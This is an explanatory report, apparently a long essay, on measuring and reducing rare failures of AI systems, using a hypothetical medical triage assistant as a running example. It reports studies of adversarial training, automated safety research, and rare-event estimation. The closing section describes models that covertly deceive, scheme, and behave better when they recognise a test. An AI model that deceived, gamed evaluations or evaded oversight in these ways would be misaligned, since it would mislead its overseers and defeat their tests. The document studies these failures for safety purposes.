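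This is the share of injuries that get past the classifier, but readers care more about the share of accepted sentences that contain an injury. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering with the baseline classifier reduced that share from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which they described as near the limit of what they could measure. The classifier accepted around 73,000 of the test snippets, so two misses are consistent with a rate of up to roughly 1 in 12,000. A service that produced a million sentences a day would let through about 30 injuries daily at the estimated rate, and more than 80 at the upper limit.

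The strict threshold probably accounts for most of this reduction, because the baseline classifier achieved it before any adversarial training. Setting a threshold takes much less work than months of attacks. But the strict one left so few failures in the ordinary test that nobody could tell whether the attacks had helped.

### Minutes to find a failure

The time attackers need to find a failure can show an improvement even when random testing finds almost nothing, because attackers search for failures and can collect many of them. For Redwood's contractors without the tool, this time rose by a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5), which is decent evidence that the final classifier was harder to fool.

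The filter was still not very hard to fool. Redwood estimated that 13 minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8, so the cost of finding a failure rose from about $8 to about $16. In the NASA analysis of flight software, each bug removed from program A1 made the next about four times as hard to find, whereas Redwood trained on some 6,000 failures to make the next one twice as hard to find. The comparison is loose, since A1's testers drew random inputs and Redwood's contractors searched deliberately, but it suggests that many failures remained.

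The measure also depends heavily on who is searching. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while Redwood's researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found more blatant ones. A team with a better tool might have found a failure in two minutes, and a less inventive team might have given up and reported that the classifier was safe.

The time it takes to find a failure also doesn't show how often failures would occur in ordinary use. A failure that takes an attacker 26 minutes to find might come up every day or never, because contractors could write any sentence they liked, including ones the generator would almost never produce. Redwood allowed this deliberately, since future AI systems might try to get past their filters and would then look for such sentences.

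### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood later judged the project more harshly than the paper did. The researchers had originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced a description of injury, and they concluded that they had fallen well short. They also regretted the tone of their first public account, which had made the results sound better than they were.

The remaining failures help to explain this. For the paper, one researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst attack that fooled the baseline implied that a character had lost a hand. In the worst one that fooled the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies only that he has died too. The failures seemed to be getting milder. But after publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the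 tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to let the sentence through.

A further check showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although human labellers had found an injury in about two-thirds of them. Redwood attributed this to the models being too small to learn much from 6,000 examples.

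The researchers also blamed their own choices. They had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. This rewarded vague descriptions, so the classifier saw few blatant injuries in training. They had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' snippets and becoming stricter only with those.

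Redwood didn't conclude that adversarial training fails in general, since better execution might have produced a better result. This caveat is reasonable, and it limits what a sceptic can conclude from the project. The task was a more basic problem, because the classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence. Such failures are benign in Christiano's sense, and Christiano, who proposed the project, had never expected anyone to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Redwood thought future experiments should use harms that only a competent model can cause, because such a model could avoid them by not acting. The triage assistant is more like the story filter, since it can kill a patient by misreading one sentence.

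### Training without examples of the failure

Redwood's attacks targeted one known failure. Developers also want training to protect against failures they haven't thought of. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) observe that ordinary adversarial training struggles with failures that differ from the attacks used in training. They tried to address this by disturbing the model's internal workings instead of its inputs.

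The standard mathematical form of adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an input in numerical form, y is the correct output, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's output is. The disturbance δ can be no larger than ε. At each step, an algorithm finds the disturbance that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output anyway. Latent adversarial training splits the model into earlier layers h and later layers g, and disturbs the numbers that pass between them:

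max L(g(h(x) + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the triage assistant, the earlier layers might turn many different descriptions into similar internal numbers that represent pressure on the chest. The developers can shift these numbers until the assistant answers "stay at home", then train it to answer "ambulance" despite the shift. One such shift may stand in for many descriptions that nobody has written down, so the developers don't have to think of the patient who feels "someone sitting on me".

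Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off only by a particular trigger. They also used it to defend against kinds of attack they had left out of training. They call it a promising tool against failures that developers haven't identified.

The method reduces the need to guess the right inputs, but it still requires a correct output for every training example and explores only a limited region around the internal states those examples produce. Developers cannot know whether a failure they haven't imagined lies inside that region. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours, so developers again have to name those behaviours first.

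### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence for the view that safety training carries over broadly comes from a study that the AI company Anthropic released in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to train ten widely studied failures out of small language models. The failures included deception, complying with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks") and agreeing with users' false beliefs ("sycophancy").

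Five agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code for rule-breaking, such as using test data or answers copied from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores, and tried again with an improved method. The agents could read each other's results.

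For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so a model that went from 60% to 90% closed 75% of its gap. They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This meant an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The researchers also kept one more benchmark for each failure entirely hidden from the agents.

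| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | a different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | a setting where the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | another family of jailbreaks |
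| Social bias | 60% | two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | another regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | other games from the same collection |
| Hallucination (claims a source doesn't support) | 40% | checking summaries against a source |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | repeated pushback from the user |

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also ran Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length.

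These results would be hard to explain if the models had learned only to pass particular tests. For instance, a model trained to resist hidden instructions in ordinary text also resisted them better when using tools.

However, the amount of carry-over varied a lot. Petri's judge scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. In three-turn conversations, the winning method against prompt injection reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The winning method against deception reduced it only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way to a perfect score of 1. It had done far better on the agents' benchmarks.

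A follow-up experiment showed that carry-over also depends on how varied the benchmarks are. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% of one gap and made the other 11.9% wider. Three larger runs on jailbreaks also produced almost no average improvement on unseen benchmarks. The triage assistant's developers should therefore collect descriptions of heart attacks from telephone transcripts, nurses' notes and patients with different first languages, and not only from the same few doctors.

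Some of the improvement also made the models less useful. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Agents could also raise safety scores by making a model refuse more requests. In the jailbreak runs, where the researchers checked for this, they rejected methods that left models willing to answer as few as 6% of harmless requests.

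### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

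On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, against an average of 20% for the human ideas. The difference between the best methods was much smaller, with the agents' top method doing only 20% better than the top human one. The humans also never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from lucky scores. Anthropic declines to treat this as a direct comparison.

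It does show that reducing a measurable failure is becoming cheap. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. In another experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that model's safety gap. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. That experiment used Petri as both the target and the measure, so its result is weaker evidence about whether improvements carry over than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

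### Failures that nobody has listed

The hidden benchmarks contained new examples of failures the researchers had already named, not new kinds of failure. A direct test would train a model against nine of the ten kinds and then measure the tenth, but in the main experiments the researchers scored each method only on the failure it was meant to fix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a fix could make another failure worse without affecting the score. In later runs on larger models, agents improved all ten kinds of behaviour at once, but all ten were targets.

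The study also couldn't measure rare failures. The researchers chose models that still failed often enough to leave room for improvement, and the average benchmark had around 200 examples. Even a perfect score on 200 independent examples would only put the failure rate below about 1 in 67. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an open problem, because agents have nothing to improve when no benchmark exists. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

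In a September 2026 assessment of its models' behaviour in a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Nobody knows how the models would have acted without earlier safety training, so some of its effect may have carried over, but not enough to prevent the problem. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

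## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The agents in Anthropic's study couldn't remove a failure through training if it was too rare to show up on a benchmark. Such failures still matter because a deployed model answers far more queries than any test contains. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 100,000 queries will find no failures about 90% of the time, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. At ten million queries a day, the same model would fail about ten times a day.

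By the 3/p rule, developers would need about three million answers without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate such low rates from far fewer tests, either by steering the tests toward likely failures or by extrapolating from something easier to observe.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

An experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per question. The researchers gave five models with safety training 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

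| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when they answer each request once, but after 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests that have drawn at least one harmful answer differs by ten percentage points between the two models. For many of these requests, the chance of a harmful answer is small but not zero, so a service with enough users will eventually produce one.

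### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Developers can run fewer tests by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose one patient in 10,000 describes chest pain in an odd way, and the triage assistant sends 1% of these patients home. It never fails with anyone else, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. A random test would need about a million descriptions to find one failure. But the developers can write a test of 2,000 descriptions, half of them odd, and should see about ten failures. Odd descriptions are 5,000 times as common in this test as among real patients, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure in the estimate. Ten failures at that weight, divided by 2,000 descriptions, give the overall failure rate of one in a million.

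In general, let p(x) be the frequency of input x in real use and q(x) its frequency in the test, and let c(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use is

the average of c(x) · p(x)/q(x), over inputs drawn from q

This estimate is right on average for any q that gives every failing input some chance of selection, but it can be badly wrong in a single test if the developers misjudge where the failures are. Suppose the assistant also fails on one in 100,000 ordinary descriptions, which makes its true failure rate about 11 in a million. The 1,000 ordinary descriptions in the test have a 99% chance of showing no failure. The developers would then still report about one in a million, with no sign of the error.

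### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way to learn where failures are likely even when the finished system almost never fails. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to control a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell, or a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training, would still have seen no falls about 7% of the time.

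A finished agent that rarely falls provides too few examples to train a predictor of falls. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the researchers used the records they already had from training to train a network that estimates f(x), the probability of failure from starting position x. To search for a failure, their program drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest f(x), and repeated this until the agent failed. The typical humanoid agent fell after 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and the typical driving agent crashed after 5 instead of 1,000.

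Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor f to estimate the failure rate with fewer episodes. They used importance sampling with q(x) proportional to p(x)·√f(x), which gives the most precise estimate if f is accurate. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. The reduction is much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

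Rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures in training often worked well, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

The predictor works only if the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They could confirm this relationship by running up to 20 million episodes in a simulator. The relationship is less likely to hold for a system that has been through adversarial training, because developers have deliberately removed earlier versions' most common failures. For example, the triage assistant's early versions sent home people with crushing chest pain. A predictor trained on those mistakes might be of little use for predicting how the final version would handle the patient who used an odd metaphor.

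*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a language model's answers instead of the questions. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) in a direction that makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this version, and the more the shift raised a harmful answer's probability, the less that answer counts toward the estimate. About 1,000 such samples gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers could hardly check estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples usually include no answer that rare.

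They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one patient's description may therefore be far off for another patient who describes the same symptoms differently.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling still depends on finding inputs that make the model fail, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed estimating the probability of failure from the model's internal structure instead.

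The proposal assumes a catastrophe detector C, a program that takes the model's output M(x) and returns 1 if acting on it would be catastrophic and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate P(C(M(x)) = 1) when x is drawn from a stated distribution. If C is also a neural network, researchers can treat the model and the detector as one network that outputs 0 or 1, and estimate how often it outputs 1.

Suppose the detector represents each output as a point in an internal space and flags it only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, researchers find a feature inside the model that would cause this, and they see that feature active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 coincide with probability

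(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Nobody could measure such a probability by sampling, but a few thousand inputs are enough to measure each of the 20 frequencies. The result depends on the assumption that the features activate independently. The 20 frequencies alone are compatible with any probability from zero to 1 in 100, and the true value could be as high as 1 in 100 if one unusual kind of input activates all 20 features together.

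One method in the proposal approximates the activations in each layer of the network with a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. It keeps only the average of each activation and the covariances, which measure how much each activation varies and how activations vary together. It uses these to calculate the averages and covariances of the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the detector's output.

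For rare events, the ignored details can matter a great deal. For example, suppose an artificial neuron turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its inputs come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output exceeds 3 about once in 740 times. A number drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as that output exceeds 3 only about once in 240,000 times. The approximation gets the average exactly right but underestimates the probability of the rare event by a factor of more than 300.

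The Alignment Research Center itself calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed. In one of its examples, a layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next layer computes the same answer again and checks that the two agree. The answers always agree, but a method that doesn't retain how the first answer was computed treats them as unrelated coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

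The researchers also admitted that they had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. They hoped for estimates good enough to detect a model that would sometimes deliberately cause harm. They didn't expect accurate estimates for every possible network, because that would require solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

### Comparing the methods where the answer is known

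*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared both approaches on models small enough for the estimates to be checked. The models were transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants, with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish. The rare event was that a particular token (a word or piece of a word) became the model's top prediction for what came next.

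To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. They tested four methods:

- One version of importance sampling favours tokens that push the model toward the target, and treats each position in the string separately.
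- Another version changes one token at a time in a random walk through whole strings, so it can find combinations that matter only together.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real cases into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.
- The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

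Both versions of importance sampling did better than both methods that extrapolate from activations. The version that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random-walk version worked better on the larger ones. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for internal methods, because importance sampling fails when no search can find the event. They imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. Internal estimates might also help in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is in effect adversarial training, because it uses the failing inputs developers have found.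 An internal estimate could give developers something to reduce when they have found none.

Importance sampling won partly because of how the methods were scored. Wu and Hilton's main score is undefined for an estimate of exactly zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers of a real system don't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same benchmark without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero, which would look the same to a hospital as a clean test.

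Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability in stages. It starts with simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations of them, and repeats. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. For a failure that kills patients, it is safer to overestimate the probability somewhat than to underestimate it.

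Even in this small setting, the true probabilities were uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so Parulekar and Liu put the standard error of the reference value for its probability at about 48%.

Internal estimates have since beaten random sampling in a more limited setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow the Alignment Research Center's layer-by-layer idea but track details beyond averages and covariances, such as how lopsided the activations are. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method did better than random sampling with the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage increased as the event became rarer.

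This is progress on what the 2024 proposal hadn't managed, but the comparison was with random sampling, not importance sampling. The networks also had random weights and Gaussian inputs. Training gives weights a structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's errors are small on average over random weights, which doesn't guarantee small errors for a triage assistant trained on millions of documents.

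### Extrapolating from near misses

A model can have some probability of giving a harmful answer even if it never gives one during testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they forecast the highest p among n queries.

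They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It allows three shapes for the far end of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst query in n has a score that about 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back to a probability gives

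−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

The constant a is negative, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst query has one of 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. It should fall by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast for 100,000 queries is therefore that the worst one gets a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the developers may never have seen a harmful answer. This forecast depends heavily on the worst query in the test. If that query's exponent had been 4.5, the forecast would be only 0.3%.

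For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. They mostly calculated the probability that the model would respond to a query with one specific harmful text, because they could do this without sampling responses. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

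The extreme-value forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was off by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

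If the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses could be small in absolute terms. The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. There the average error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5.

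Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a day of use at ten million queries spans four orders of magnitude, and extrapolating to a year at that volume spans more than six. Jones and colleagues believe the method would extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

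### When the assumptions fail

A forecast from near misses works only if the failures in deployment belong to the same smooth tail as the worst cases in the test. Suppose one patient in 50,000 pastes in a message from a pharmacy that ends "no further action needed", and the triage assistant then tells her to stay at home. A test of 1,000 descriptions probably contains no such message, and its ten worst cases may all be odd metaphors for chest pain. Even if those ten fell on a straight line, the forecast could still miss the pharmacy failure. It could also miss the failures of a model that behaves well only when tested, if its behaviour in tests includes no near misses.

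All of these estimates also depend on using the right distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton knew p(x) exactly because they generated the strings themselves, but nobody knows exactly how often patients use a particular metaphor. If we assume that one patient in 10,000 gives an odd description and the true rate is one in 1,000, the importance-sampling estimate for the triage assistant is ten times too low. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release to make the assumption about distributions more plausible, and this would also help with estimating p(x).

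These estimates also depend on detecting failures accurately. Uesato and colleagues only had to check whether the body had fallen, and Wu and Hilton which token came out. Detecting bad medical advice is much harder, and small detection errors matter more when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the detector wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high, and nearly all the flagged answers will be false alarms.

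Another AI model judged the answers to the 313 harmful requests, and its false alarms could also have inflated those results. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer among 10,000 harmless ones 63% of the time. Olmo-3-7B's figure was only 17.9%, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000, which is too few to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

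People can find false alarms by reading the flagged answers. An answer that the detector wrongly passes is harder to find because it is mixed in with the good ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI model as the detector, giving it extra time, and letting it question the stronger model about its proposals. The researchers say they don't yet know how to build a detector that works well enough. If the stronger model knows of a harmful action that the weaker one can never recognise, even a perfect estimate of P(C(M(x)) = 1) would miss it.

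The estimate matters less if a detector is reliable and practical to run on every output, because developers could use it to block the harmful ones. It is most useful when the detector is too slow or expensive for that. For example, a hospital could ask a panel of cardiologists to judge a few thousand of an assistant's answers, but not all of them.

### Using an estimate in a deployment decision

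A high estimate is fairly easy to act on. If developers forecast that some query in the first 100,000 will get a dangerous answer 1.7% of the time, they can delay the release and look for that query. They lose some time whether they find a failure to fix or learn that the forecast was wrong.

A low estimate needs much more support before a hospital can use it to approve a release. The hospital first has to decide what failure rate it can accept and estimate how far off the method might be. If it accepts one dangerous answer in 100,000 and the method is often wrong by a factor of 50, the estimate should be below one in five million. Even that isn't enough if the method can be off by much more than a factor of 50, as it sometimes appears to have been in Jones and colleagues' main experiments.

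The method also needs a record of correct estimates on similar systems, and so far the most precise checks come from toy models and simulators. Developers could build such a record by planting rare failures at known rates in copies of the triage assistant and asking a separate team to estimate those rates. The planted failures should include some with no near misses. Accurate estimates would be decent evidence that the method can detect failures of those kinds, but the test would cover only kinds that people had thought of. Parulekar and Liu don't regard their estimates as certified bounds, and they recommend combining them with tests on real inputs and a safety analysis of the particular use.

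A gradual release would let the hospital check the forecasts against real patients. It could use the first 1,000 descriptions to forecast how the assistant will do on the next 10,000, have a nurse read every reply in the meantime, and expand only if the forecast proves accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method in a similar way, with developers monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and continually updating the forecast. Each forecast then only has to extend one order of magnitude, a range over which they have tested the method. After retraining the assistant, the hospital would have to start again with a small number of descriptions.

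## Models trained not to deceive, and able to recognise tests

When we measure or forecast a failure rate from tests, we assume that the system will behave in use as it does in tests. For instance, we assume that the triage assistant would answer a message the same way whether a patient wrote it or a doctor made it up for a test. Recent language models can often tell tests from real use, so this assumption needs its own evidence. That evidence needs to be especially good if the failure is deception, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well whenever it detects a test.

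In September 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported an attempt to train models not to deceive. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines "scheming" as pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe a secret aim directly, so the researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found these in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in leading models from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI said it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

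### Training from written rules

If developers penalise covert actions until they disappear, the model may have become honest or it may have learned to hide its deception better, and both would look the same in a behavioural test. Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* had already shown that safety training can leave a bad behaviour in place if the behaviour appears only under certain conditions.

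OpenAI and Apollo therefore tried to teach the models principles that would also apply in unfamiliar situations. They wrote a short set of rules and used a method called deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini to read the rules and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, direct or indirect. Other rules require the model to report violations, to assume that a doubtful action breaks the rules, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't do the task within them. The model may not make exceptions for new situations or for a greater good.

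The hope is that a principle will cover cases missing from the training examples. The triage assistant's developers could similarly train it to reason from a written rule about suspected heart attacks, which might help with the patient who felt "someone sitting on me". According to OpenAI, the trained models quoted the rules and applied them in new environments. This is encouraging, but a model trained to cite rules will tend to cite them, so the citations are only moderate evidence that the rules explain its behaviour.

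### A thirtyfold reduction, and a twofold one

To test whether the training carried over, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which are simulated situations that give a model a task and some opportunity to deceive. Different researchers built these independently of the training environments, using other methods and for other uses. OpenAI also ran a separate test on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, falsely claim to have fixed a user's code.

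| Measure | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 32-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

Such a large reduction in unfamiliar environments would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised the right answers to the training cases. But those environments tested for a failure the researchers had already named, as did the hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's study of automated researchers.

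OpenAI describes the failures that remained as rare but serious. An average doesn't show where they occurred. If 180 environments counted equally, a model that was honest in 179 of them and deceptive 72% of the time in the other would average 0.4%. In a high-stakes setting, that one environment could matter more than all the others. The 0.4% figure is also not a forecast for everyday use, because the researchers designed the environments to bring out bad behaviour.

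In the realistic chats, the trained model still deceived users about one time in seven. OpenAI cautions that it measured deception differently here, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller. It suggests that the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed. Another possibility is that falsely claiming success differs somewhat from the covert actions that the training targeted.

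### How much of the improvement was recognition

Both models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. After the training, this reasoning showed more awareness of being tested. To find out whether this awareness affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added them. This is causal evidence that recognising tests lowered the measured rates of covert actions, so the models would probably behave worse in situations that don't look like tests.

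OpenAI's summary gives the direction of this effect and not its size, but some arithmetic limits how much it could explain. Suppose the trained o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and let a be the share of tests it recognises. Its rate of covert actions in the other tests is then

0.4% / (1 − a)

If the model recognises half the tests, the rate in the others is 0.8%. If it recognises 90%, the rate is 4%, and the thirtyfold improvement shrinks to about threefold. Recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised about 97% of the tests. The untrained model presumably recognised some tests too, which makes the required share higher.

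So the training probably made o3 more honest, but the headline figure could overstate the gain several times over. The arithmetic also assumes that the tests o3 recognises are otherwise similar to the ones it doesn't. If it mainly recognises the most tempting tests, its behaviour in the rest is weak evidence of what it would do when a real situation is that tempting.

Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out training against deception. OpenAI found that models also became more aware of being tested during reinforcement learning meant only to improve their abilities.

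### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking models directly. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also guessed "test" too often.

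A model that believed every conversation was a test would have no reason to behave differently in real use, so its test results would carry over. Tests become unreliable when a model can distinguish them from real use. A model that often suspects it is being tested during tests therefore tells us little until someone has also measured how often it suspects this in real use.

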